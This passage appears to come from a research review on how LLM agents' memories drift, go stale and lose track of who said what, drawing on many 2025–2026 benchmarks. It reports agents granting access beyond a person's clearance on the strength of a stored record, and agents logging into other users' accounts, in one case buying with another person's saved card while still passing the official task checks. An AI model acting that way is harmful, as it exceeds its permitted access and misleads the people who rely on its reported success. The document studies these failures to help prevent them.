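Drift, updating and staleness all leave the same sentence in the store here, so telling which one occurred requires checking what Priya said and when. A drifted record can still be true by luck, as it would be if Priya had started lessons without telling the assistant.

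A stale record was once true but no longer is. It can still be useful for questions about the past. *PACMI* (2026) counts an answer as an error if it treats an old memory as current, but not if it uses the memory as evidence of how things used to be. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that overwriting an entry erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the person has only withdrawn. But a store that never overwrites keeps contradictory entries, with nothing to mark which one the agent should follow.

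Researchers use terms such as "drift" and "hallucination" inconsistently. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates "semantic drift", the gradual distortion of a record through rewriting, from "temporal obsolescence", in which a correct record goes out of date. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) groups fabricated, mistaken, conflicting and missing records as "memory hallucination". *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies "hallucination" more broadly, to any fictitious or erroneous operation in an agent's reasoning, action, perception, memory or communication. A published hallucination rate may therefore combine drift with outdated, missing and fabricated records.

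### Whether the first record matches the conversation

Some memory software records which passages of a conversation each memory came from. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) used these citations to audit 400 unedited memories, a method they call DerivAudit. Two memory-writing programs wrote the memories from two public collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. Language models first judged whether the cited passages supported each memory, then judged it again with up to 12 more passages from the same conversation. A keyword search found these extra passages, looking only at the conversation up to the point where the program wrote the memory.

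The cited passages alone did not support 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem ones. In both collections, the wider history supported about 60% of these, so the program had often cited too little. But 17% to 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. That share may be somewhat too high because a keyword search can miss the relevant passage, although Liu and Zhao classed cases where the search hit its limit as unresolved rather than unsupported. Human reviewers agreed with the models' labels on 96% of a sample.

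About one record in five was already inaccurate before any rewriting. The share was lower among ChatGPT's memories, but GPT-4o graded those on a more lenient scale.

A second model could check each memory before it is stored. Liu and Zhao tried this with three open models on the 391 memories whose status was clear, 313 supported and 78 unsupported. The checkers received either the cited passages, the wider history, or the wider history with a list of all the memory's claims. The table shows the share of the 78 unsupported memories that each checker accepted.

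| Checker | Cited passages | Wider history | Wider history and list of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

Even with the list, the checkers accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported memories. Seeing more of the conversation made Gemma and Llama more lenient, but it helped all three checkers keep good memories. Among good memories whose citations were incomplete, Gemma accepted 58.0% when it saw only the citations and 95.5% when it saw the wider history. The test included only 78 bad memories, so the smaller differences in the table, including all of Qwen's improvement, could be due to chance.

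Giving checkers a longer list of statements to confirm can also make them reject good memories. Liu and Zhao took good memories, left them unchanged, and asked the checkers to confirm four additional true statements. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. Used as a gate, the Gemma checker would have kept out nearly all memories, true as well as false.

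### True facts in a false combination

Many unsupported memories are made up entirely of things the user did say, joined in a way the user did not. Liu and Zhao give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." Suppose the user mentioned the move in one conversation and the job in another. Both facts are true, but the user may have moved to be near a sister and found the job later, in which case the memory is wrong about the reason for the move.

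Liu and Zhao therefore count a memory as supported only if the evidence supports every part of its meaning:

supported(m, E) = 1 if E supports every o in O(m), and 0 otherwise

Here m is the memory, E is the evidence, and O(m) is the list of everything m states or implies. For the Boston memory, the list contains the move, the job, the claim that both have happened, and the causal link between them. A checker that checks the move and the job but not the link will pass the memory.

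The programs in the audit made such mistakes unprompted. In one conversation Tim said he was learning the violin, and in another he said he had been playing the piano for about four months. The program recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. The passages cited for this memory seemed to support it, and only the wider history revealed the error. Sam, who was learning to draw, complained about his new phone, and the program recorded that he was occasionally frustrated with his progress in drawing. Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and had supportive friends, but the program recorded that she was "actively building" the academy with their support.

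Checkers find these combinations hard to catch when the details they combine are far apart in the history. In 70 sets of constructed examples, Liu and Zhao kept the memory the same but moved the relevant passages. When the passages were spread out, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the false memories if it judged each one as a whole, and 11.4% if it worked from a list of claims. The true details contributed more to these errors than the length of the history did. Qwen accepted 88% of the false memories when it judged them as a whole with those details present, but only 10% when irrelevant text of the same length replaced them.

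Maya's household assistant can end up with a worse picture of Tom even if it writes each original record carefully. Suppose it has noted, with all her caveats, that Maya suspects Tom may leave his job. Tom then asks for help spending less this summer, and the assistant notes that too. Overnight, consolidation merges the two records into "Tom may leave his job and is cutting his spending to prepare." Tom never said why he wanted to save, but the merged record makes his request look like confirmation of Maya's suspicion.

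### Extraction, updating and answering, tested separately

When an assistant gives a wrong answer about a user, the error may have arisen when it first stored the information, when it later updated its memory, or when it produced the answer. Most tests score only the answer. Chen and colleagues built HaluMem to measure each stage. They scripted the lives of 20 simulated users, including changes of job, health and taste, and turned the scripts into about 30,000 rounds of dialogue. The scripts gave them 14,948 points that a system should remember, which they could compare with its stored memories after each session. They also asked the systems 3,467 questions, and GPT-4o did the scoring.

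The table shows results for the shorter version of the test, which has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. All the systems are memory products or research systems that developers can attach to a language model.

| System | Points stored | Stored records that were accurate | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
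| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Mem0, graph version | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% | 19.3% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Zep | not measurable | not measurable | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The remaining questions went unanswered because there was no memory to draw on. Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, which performed best. The data and code are public, so others can check the result.

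The systems missed between 37% and 94% of the updates, but none revised more than about 1.2% of the points incorrectly. Chen and colleagues caution against concluding from this that staleness is a far bigger problem than drift at the updating stage. A system that never stored the original fact has nothing to revise, so few cases reached the point where a false revision was possible. The systems that stored more also updated more and answered better.

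HaluMem gives more evidence of drift during extraction. Fewer than 62% of the records in any store were accurate, though the records that matched a scripted point were right 86% to 92% of the time. Many of the errors were in extra material that a system had no reason to store. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made her reconsider her earlier dislike of them, and the system records that she dislikes parrots. An assistant's own mistake can also become a record about the user, who never said it. Chen and colleagues had the assistant insert false recollections into the dialogue, which the user did not challenge, and then checked whether the systems stored them. Mem0 ignored 57% of them and MemOS only 45%.

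In the longer version, irrelevant chat brings each user's history to about a million tokens. Mem0 then stored 3.2% of the points, while MemOS stored 81.9% but ignored only 29% of the false recollections. Both systems handled the long history poorly, and the scores don't measure which failure would annoy users more.

### What repeated rewriting does

Lam and colleagues illustrate drift with a hypothetical example. A user says, "I like mild spicy food." A first summary changes this to "likes spicy food" and a later one to "loves very spicy food", until the agent recommends wings made with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies. No single step looks outrageous, and each makes the next one easier. Lam and colleagues didn't run a system to test whether this happens or how often.

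Liu and Zhao followed real records through repeated extraction and consolidation. They looked for changes in timing, such as an event that moves from next year to this year, and changes in status, such as a plan or possibility that is later recorded as having already happened. The table shows the share of records with each kind of change.

| Model that wrote the memories | Kind of change | At extraction | By round 4 |
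|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Status | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | Timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Status | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao call these figures descriptive rather than causal. The set of records, the writing model's settings and the range of cited passages also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. Both models are mid-sized and open, and a stronger model might do better.

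In the same work, Liu and Zhao tested how a distorted memory affects a model's answers. They kept the context fixed except for one memory, which was correct, distorted or missing. On questions whose answer the distortion changed, the distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points over the correct one, depending on the model. On questions that only this memory could answer, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points. The effects are so large partly because the researchers aimed the questions at the altered detail, and the set of memories was small. Most everyday questions won't depend on the one word that changed. When they do, the models seem unable to catch the error, since they take the memory as given.

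Larger experiments have tested memories of tasks rather than of people. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write down lessons from tasks such as solving puzzles or using a website, and keep revising those lessons. In the clearest case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved 19 puzzles from the ARC-AGI family, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, without any memory. The researchers then had it write and repeatedly revise lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. With the lessons in its prompt, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 54%. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results show it to be the accuracy.) Accuracy stayed at 100% when the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass. The solutions were the same both times, so the repeated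 revision caused the damage.

Newer models show a milder version of the pattern when they manage their own memory over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. The other two models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ended at or below their starting scores.

How far this carries over to memories of people is uncertain. Checking the answer to a puzzle can expose a bad lesson, but a slightly wrong note about someone's taste may never cause a visible failure. Still, one of the causes that Zhang and colleagues identify has an obvious counterpart in memories of people. Abstraction tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, and "prefers short emails when travelling" could become "prefers short emails" in the same way.

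### How many rewrites a qualification survives

A little arithmetic shows why small losses matter. Suppose a record contains a qualification such as "next year" or "when travelling", and each rewrite keeps it with probability p. If the rewrites are independent, the probability that it survives n of them is

P(n) = pⁿ

If a qualification survives each rewrite with probability p = 0.9, it survives ten rewrites with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and it is more likely than not to be gone after seven. If a record has three such qualifications, all three survive ten rewrites with probability 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. Even a very careful process will probably lose a qualification if it runs often enough. With p = 0.99 and one rewrite a night, the probability that a qualification lasts a year is about 0.03.

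Independence here means that the chance of loss is the same at every rewrite, regardless of what happened at earlier ones. Real systems break this assumption. The same model usually does every rewrite with the same instructions, so it may consistently keep some kinds of qualification and drop others. Suppose the model always keeps half of all qualifications, and each of the others survives a rewrite with probability 0.8. The average survival rate for the first rewrite is still 0.9, but about 55% survive ten rewrites, because most of the losses happen early and half the qualifications are never lost. Many records also go long periods without being rewritten. Mem0, for example, reconsiders a stored fact only when a new one resembles it.

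Other features make the drift worse than the formula implies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early abstractions anchor later rewrites, because the model reuses its own mistakes as context. Once one record has lost the words "next year", merging it with other records can remove the words from those too. When a qualification has disappeared from every copy, rewriting alone cannot restore it, though it can make existing mistakes worse.

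In Liu and Zhao's results with Gemma as the writer, the share of records whose status was intact fell from 84% at extraction to 22% by round 4. If the four rounds were independent rewrites of the same records, each would have preserved the status with a probability of about 0.71. The records weren't the same throughout, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that 0.9 isn't too pessimistic for a model of that size.

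### When the person really has changed

An agent could avoid drift by never editing its records, but they would then become outdated. Several benchmarks published in 2026 test whether systems detect that a person has changed, and most exclude the easy case in which the person announces the change.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they broke a leg playing basketball. The two remarks appear within up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation, and the system must then answer three kinds of question. One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the user still does, and asks for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". A third simply asks for a commuting plan for the week.

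The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When both remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, it scored 92% on the direct question, 71% on the neutral request and 30% on the question with the false assumption. When a change in one thing affected another, as with the leg and the commute, the scores were 69%, 55% and 14%. So the model could often identify an outdated memory when asked directly, but still accepted it when the user's wording implied that it was current.

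Five existing memory systems scored between 5% and 18%. The low scores are partly due to the model they ran on, GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old and scored 8.7% without them. But the results for LightMem, the best of the five, also point to a weakness in the memory itself. When a new remark came in, LightMem's search found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of the entries it found as needing an update. On the direct questions, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but still failed on more than half of the questions where it did. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that decides, as it writes to memory, whether each affected record should stay active, be replaced, become history or count as unknown. It scored 68.0% with the same small model, though on a test the same team designed. It did worse than Gemini on the neutral requests.

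Some of the scenarios require a bold inference. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The system is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday. Updating the address on this evidence would reduce staleness at the risk of drift.

For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to rate their everyday preferences over 13 weeks, including six that each person thought a planned event might affect. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of those six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The researchers then generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences changed at a similar rate. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive,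 then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but doesn't state the new preference at that point. A later question offers five possible replies, including one that fits her old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the test included only questions that five models got wrong without the history. When the models answered wrongly about a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects appear in all 25 models, but they are small, and most of the difficulty is in working out any preference from a long history.

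A follow-up with two newer models gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues cut the history down to the relevant conversations, which should have made the change easy to spot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Their scores rose by 22 and 11 points when the user stated the change in one added sentence, so the models often failed to infer the change from evidence they could read. On a sample of 60 questions, a majority of three human annotators picked the intended new preference 86.7% of the time. Their task was easier, though, because they read only the user's side of the decisive conversation and were shown the old preference.

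Systems do better on other tests, which cover different kinds of change. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), some short-term preferences expire. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a textual memory, scored 79.9% but still used the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases. *EvoArena* (2026) includes preferences that change up to five times, so a system has to track the direction of change as well as the latest preference.

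### Keeping the transcript

Storing a person's exact words avoids the drift that rewriting can cause, and it preserves wording such as "next year" and "might". Zhang and colleagues found that agents given their raw records of past tasks did about as well as agents given polished lessons. When agents could choose, they mostly kept the raw records, and they scored twice as high as agents that had to consolidate their records after every round.

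The first difficulty is finding the right passage, because the passage that shows a change often doesn't mention the thing that changed. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten retrieved turns in HorizonBench, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the retrieval method. A keyword search found the conversation about the decisive life event for 18.5% of the questions, while a random draw of the same size would be expected to find it for 22.1%. A remark about a promotion, for example, shares few words with a question about whether it is better to be respected or liked.

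Summaries can track changing preferences better than raw text, because the model has already done some of the sorting. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) gives the illustrative example of one user whose tastes in food shifted over 20 tasks. A summary that the model kept revising had crossed out spicy food and pork, while a search through raw text kept returning whatever resembled the question. In *PersonaMem-v3*, GPT-5.5 also followed changes better with a textual memory (79.9%) than with the long history itself (73.1%). In HorizonBench, however, notes lowered performance. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon took notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record changed preferences, and then answered from the notes. They scored 21.5% and 42.0%, well below their scores when reading the conversations themselves. Whether a summary helps seems to depend on whether the model noticed the change when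 writing it.

The second drawback of raw records is their length. Six months of conversation in HorizonBench come to about 163,000 tokens per user, and some histories exceed 250,000. Reading a whole history for every question is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues favour raw records but accept that they grow without limit and that agents will eventually need abstraction.

The third drawback is the risk to privacy. A summary of Maya's year might leave out her remark about Tom, but a transcript keeps it word for word, along with everything else she said about other people. Anyone who gains access to the store can read all of it.

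A compromise is to let the agent work from short records and keep the transcript for checking them. Lam and colleagues propose an append-only log of what was said, against which the software periodically corrects the working memory. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, T rewrites can add up to T × ε. Correcting the memory after every N rewrites limits the error to about N × ε. With nightly rewrites and weekly corrections, the limit after a year is about 7ε instead of 365ε. This assumes that each correction brings the memory back close to the log, and Lam and colleagues haven't tested that assumption. Even if it holds, weekly corrections may not be frequent enough. A qualification that survives each rewrite with probability 0.9 has only a 48% chance of surviving seven, so the agent would more likely than not have lost it by the end of each week.

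The correction step must also distinguish drift from a real change, which Lam and colleagues describe as an open problem. A checker that rejects whatever conflicts with established records would catch many distortions, but it could reject a user's new address.

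## Who said it, about whom, and how surely

People often remember a fact but forget where they got it. Someone may know that a colleague is getting divorced but be unable to say whether the colleague told them, a friend mentioned it, or they guessed it from a missing ring. Psychologists call working out where a memory came from source monitoring, and Marcia Johnson and her colleagues published an influential account of it in 1993. On this account, people judge a memory's source from its details, such as remembered sights and sounds and what else was happening at the time, because the memory has no label naming its source. If they were distracted when they learned the fact, they have fewer details to use and make more mistakes. Reality monitoring is a special case of source monitoring in which people distinguish what they perceived from what they only thought.

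Language models have versions of the same problem. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models identified sources almost perfectly when tested on one item at a time, but after a delay they did better on items they had been given than on items they had produced. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when a document in the prompt agrees with what a model learned in training, the model's answer can't show which one it used.

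Unlike a person, an agent with a memory store has software that can record the source beside each fact. Provenance is the information about who said something, when, and in what context. The household assistant's record "Tom is leaving his job" left out that Maya said it and that she was unsure. A record can also attach a fact to the wrong person. Suppose Leila tells a health assistant, "My brother thinks Dad might be diabetic." If the assistant stores "User is diabetic", it may plan Leila's meals around diabetes, though the remark was about her father.

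### How a casual remark becomes a clearance

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how much the certainty of a record matters when an agent acts on it. The agent controlled access to resources by comparing a person's clearance (viewer, editor, admin or owner) with the level each request required. It then granted the request, denied it, or escalated it if it couldn't reliably determine the clearance. An invented employee, Alice, was only a viewer, but the agent's memory described her as an admin.

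Kwon tested how such a record could arise by giving short messages to Mem0 and to LangMem, another product that turns conversations into stored facts. One message, a complaint about a broken coffee machine, included the remark "Alice made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Both products stored a similar plain record for all five wordings Kwon tried, while a store that kept each message word for word did not.

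Kwon describes these messages as hedged, but none of the five contains a word such as "probably" or "apparently". They are plain statements made in passing, and the products mostly removed the speaker and the conversational setting. A smaller test of Zep, which stores facts as a graph, gives better evidence that memory products remove doubt. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a plain fact for 11 of 12 invented people and dropped the name of the source for all 12, though it kept the original message alongside. It never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact.

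Kwon then put differently worded records directly into the prompt instead of using the memory products, so that only the wording varied. The table shows how often each model granted Alice something she was not allowed to have. An agent that treats the false record as true scores 81%, which is determined by the mix of requests.

| Wording of the record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5-72B | Llama 3.1-70B |
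|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, credited to "the system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" that Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hedged, with "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
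| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming a user as the source of an unhedged claim clearly reduced wrong grants only in Claude Haiku 4.5. Falsely crediting the claim to an official system made no difference because the models already believed it completely. Hedging the claim cut wrong grants by at least half in every model and to zero in the two Claude models.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to confidence and not to source. The table supports this for flat claims, but less clearly for claims marked "a user thinks". GPT-4o-mini, Qwen and Llama still granted some requests when the record contained "probably", but none when it also contained "a user thinks". The choice of verb may explain this, since "thinks" is itself a hedge and "states" is not. In a second task, where an agent approved expenses against an inflated budget, adding "a user thinks" helped some models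 and hurt others.

Some expressions of doubt barely change what models do. Told that "Alice is reportedly an admin", four models still granted the full 81% of requests, and Llama granted 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted these requests even though its written reasoning mentioned, in 18 of the 19 grants, that nobody had verified the clearance. GPT-4o-mini and Llama reasoned as if the word "reportedly" weren't there. GPT-5.4, a newer model, largely discounted hearsay and granted only 5% of requests across several wordings, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini granted 41%.

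Kwon tested whether the models simply tend to approve requests by reversing the facts, so that Alice really was an admin but the memory called her a viewer. When the record stated this flatly, all three models tested denied every legitimate request. When the record was hedged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama escalated instead, while GPT-4o-mini kept denying. The models were therefore following the record whether it overstated or understated Alice's access.

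Retrieval is unlikely to separate doubtful records from firm ones. In the embedding model Kwon used, "Alice is probably an admin" had a similarity of 0.91 to "Alice's clearance is admin", while a confident paraphrase scored 0.90.

### A correction the agent never saw

A record that was true when written can lead to the same mistake. Kwon wrote longer conversations in which someone mentioned early on that Alice had become an admin, and the talk then moved to other things. In one version, a later message in the same session said that she had lost the role. Mem0 and LangMem both revised their records, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests with either product. In the other version, Alice lost the role in a session that the memory product never processed. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with Mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem.

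However its memory was worded, the agent could not have known about an event that nobody had mentioned to it, but a date could have prompted it to check whether the memory was still true. Mem0 kept an approximate date, but LangMem stored that Alice was promoted "last week", which will seem just as recent in a year. This problem is staleness, and it can occur without the drift that comes from repeated rewriting.

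A second source solved the problem in the test. When the agent could look Alice up in a staff directory, three models each decided all 30 requests correctly, without escalating any. They succeeded because the directory was accurate by design, so the result shows only that models use a reliable source when they have one. Most records about people's minds can't be checked against a directory. Tom knows best whether he wants to leave his job, but the assistant can't ask him without risking Maya's secret.

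Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, used constructed cases, so the study can't show how often such errors happen in real products. The models ran at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next word, so the percentages describe these particular cases and aren't estimates with a margin of error. In a partial rerun at temperature 0.7, the gap between flat and hedged claims remained. The finding about sources weakened a little, because GPT-4o-mini wrongly granted 40% of the requests above Alice's clearance when claims were attributed, down from 67%.

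### Several speakers in one conversation

In a group chat, an agent has to know who is speaking to answer a question like "What did I agree to?", because the answer is different for each person. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory systems can handle such questions. They had GPT-5 write workplace chats in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance, with 30,000 messages in each field and between 6 and 18 participants. Each participant had a role, a tone and a level of expertise. GPT-4o-mini built the memories and GPT-5 answered questions from them.

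The table gives accuracy on the whole test and on three kinds of question that depend on who said what. The first two systems search the original messages, by keyword and by embedding. The others first turn the messages into notes, facts, graphs or indexed passages.

| System | Decisions that changed | Terms that vary by speaker | Questions about the asker | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 25.2% | 14.2% | 40.8% | 43.2% |
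| Embedding search | 23.4% | 21.7% | 46.9% | 38.0% |
| GraphRAG | 14.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| Mem0 | 4.7% | 11.3% | 20.4% | 25.7% |
| MemGPT | 17.8% | 20.8% | 28.6% | 28.2% |
| A-Mem | 22.4% | 26.4% | 46.9% | 35.1% |
| HippoRAG | 27.1% | 30.2% | 42.9% | 39.7% |
| Hindsight | 17.8% | 37.7% | 40.8% | 46.0% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that an agent with ordinary retrieval had failed to answer. This selection should lower the scores of the two search methods more than those of the memory systems, yet keyword search still beat every system except Hindsight overall. The differences in the column about the asker are less reliable, because the percentages imply only 49 such questions, which makes each question worth about two points.

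In one example from the finance chat, a compliance officer asked who had to agree with him on formatting rules. He had named Finance and Data Engineering in an earlier message. The memory system, A-Mem, ranked three posts by a data analyst highest because the analyst had written more about the topic. The officer's own message didn't appear in the results, and the agent gave no answer. Every note A-Mem retrieved had its author's name on it, but the search ranked notes by topic, regardless of who was asking.

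Mem0 lost more because it had reduced several people's messages to the same line, which gave only the project's phase, and the agent guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". HippoRAG found similar requests from other people, and the agent merged them into one long list. Hindsight also rewrote the message heavily, but its note recorded that the officer needed agreement from Finance and Data Engineering, and the agent answered correctly. So rewriting can preserve what matters if the speaker's name stays in the same sentence as the request.

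Yang and colleagues trace most errors to retrieval. Depending on the system, the right message failed to reach the model in 41% to 79% of questions, while the model received it but still answered wrongly in 7% to 24%. They blame two assumptions that current systems inherit from one-to-one chat. The systems use a user's identity to separate memory stores rather than to interpret what people say, and they resolve conflicts by overwriting the older statement. If Ana wants the launch in May and Ben later says he wants it in June, neither has changed their mind, but a system that keeps only the later statement loses Ana's opinion.

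### One person's fact in another person's task

An agent that serves a whole team can also wrongly apply what is true of one person to another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination. The information is valid for the person who gave it and does damage only when the agent reuses it for another user. In an invented example, a sales manager tells the team's agent to leave refunds out of revenue, and the agent saves the rule. A month later an accountant asks for the quarter's revenue and gets a figure that ignores refunds. Nobody lied to the agent, and each stored record may be accurate, but the agent didn't record that the rule was only for the sales manager's reports.

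Sharing a store doesn't always lead to harm, because an agent can have another person's information in its prompt without acting on it. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured how often each happens. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as shopping, email and payments, and filled a shared store with 763 past logins from its 99 invented users. When an agent needed to log in to an app, the retrieved notes contained somebody else's password for that app 84.7% of the time. DeepSeek's model used another person's account in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the passwords as facts about the current user.

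The agents behaved much worse when they had no better option. In a stress test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own password for one app with another person's valid password and varied how the memory described the replacement. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 35, in which each model acted in the other person's account.

| Wording of the memory | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
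|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Same record, owner in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Same note, "Earlier session for" the named owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in the owner's name. Across these tasks and an earlier set, the name reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 pairs of runs. A tag at the end of the record worked for Grok 4.7 but hardly at all for Claude Sonnet 5 or gpt-oss-120b. Putting the owner's name at the start of the line instead cut misuse to 4 tasks for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet. These versions differ in grammar and in the position of the name, so the test can't show which difference matters.

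So and colleagues repeated the test with an app whose usernames are phone numbers. Naming the owner still reduced misuse from 17 of 35 tasks to none in both DeepSeek and Sonnet, so the models weren't just noticing that a username looked like the wrong name. Telling the agent to use only the user's own passwords was less effective, reducing misuse from 31 to 13 tasks for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

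An ordinary test of whether the agent finished its task can miss the damage. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official checks while logged in as somebody else. In one of them, DeepSeek's model bought the earbuds the user had asked for, but with another person's saved card. That record ended with a tag giving the owner's name.

The high rates come from a situation that So and colleagues designed to bring out the effect of wording. When the user's own password was also in memory, misuse fell from 31 tasks to 1 for DeepSeek and to none for Sonnet. When all the passwords in memory were the user's own, each model completed three to five fewer tasks if the notes included owners' names. The study tested only passwords. A note about a nut allergy could affect the wrong person's dinner order in the same way, but a wrong preference doesn't fail or succeed as visibly as a login.

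The names in Kwon's study and in So and colleagues' study gave the agents different kinds of information, so the results needn't conflict, even though a name changed the agents' behaviour in one study and mostly didn't in the other. In Kwon's test, "a user states" identified the speaker, which bears on whether the claim is true, whereas the name in the password test identified the subject, which bears on whether the record is relevant. A model can distinguish a login for Norman from one for Denise without judging anybody's reliability.

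### What agents hear from other agents

Agents also learn about the world from one another, and a claim can lose its source each time it passes between them. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) studied how easily a group can talk an agent out of a correct answer. They used 4,838 multiple-choice questions. A model first answered alone, then read a discussion in which other agents argued for the same wrong answer. In a delayed version, software condensed the discussion into a short summary of beliefs, and the model answered alone with only that summary as background.

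The table shows how many initially correct answers became wrong when the other agents had no special roles.

| Model | Right after the discussion | From the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |

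GPT-5 recovered almost completely once the discussion was removed, but Claude 3.5 Haiku kept nearly all its new errors. Llama 3.1-8B did worse with the summary than with the discussion. A summary of beliefs tends to leave out who argued for them and how, so the model has less information it could use to question them.

Xu and colleagues also tried groups with assigned roles, including a false expert and a doubter who is eventually convinced. These groups were usually more persuasive at first. The results for the delayed version are hard to use because the published figures conflict. GPT-5's overall error rate rises from 18% to 39%, but it reportedly gets only 1.7% of its initially correct answers wrong, which would raise its error rate to about 19% at most.

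Larger groups without roles were more persuasive, up to about seven agents. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of lost answers grew from about 37% with one other agent to about 56% with seven. Seven agents repeating one false story provide no more evidence than one agent, just as three notes of one remark by Tom shouldn't count as three remarks.

Telling GPT-4o to examine the discussion for signs of persuasion reduced the share of correct answers it lost from 46.0% to 26.5%. Telling it to settle on its own answer first reduced the share to 17.8%. The second method won't work for most facts about a user, because the agent learned nothing in training about Leila's father or Tom's job. Training a model to resist false claims can also have a side effect. Llama 3.1-8B, trained only on examples of such resistance, gave up 38.5% of its correct answers when the rest of the group was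 right. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most false claims.

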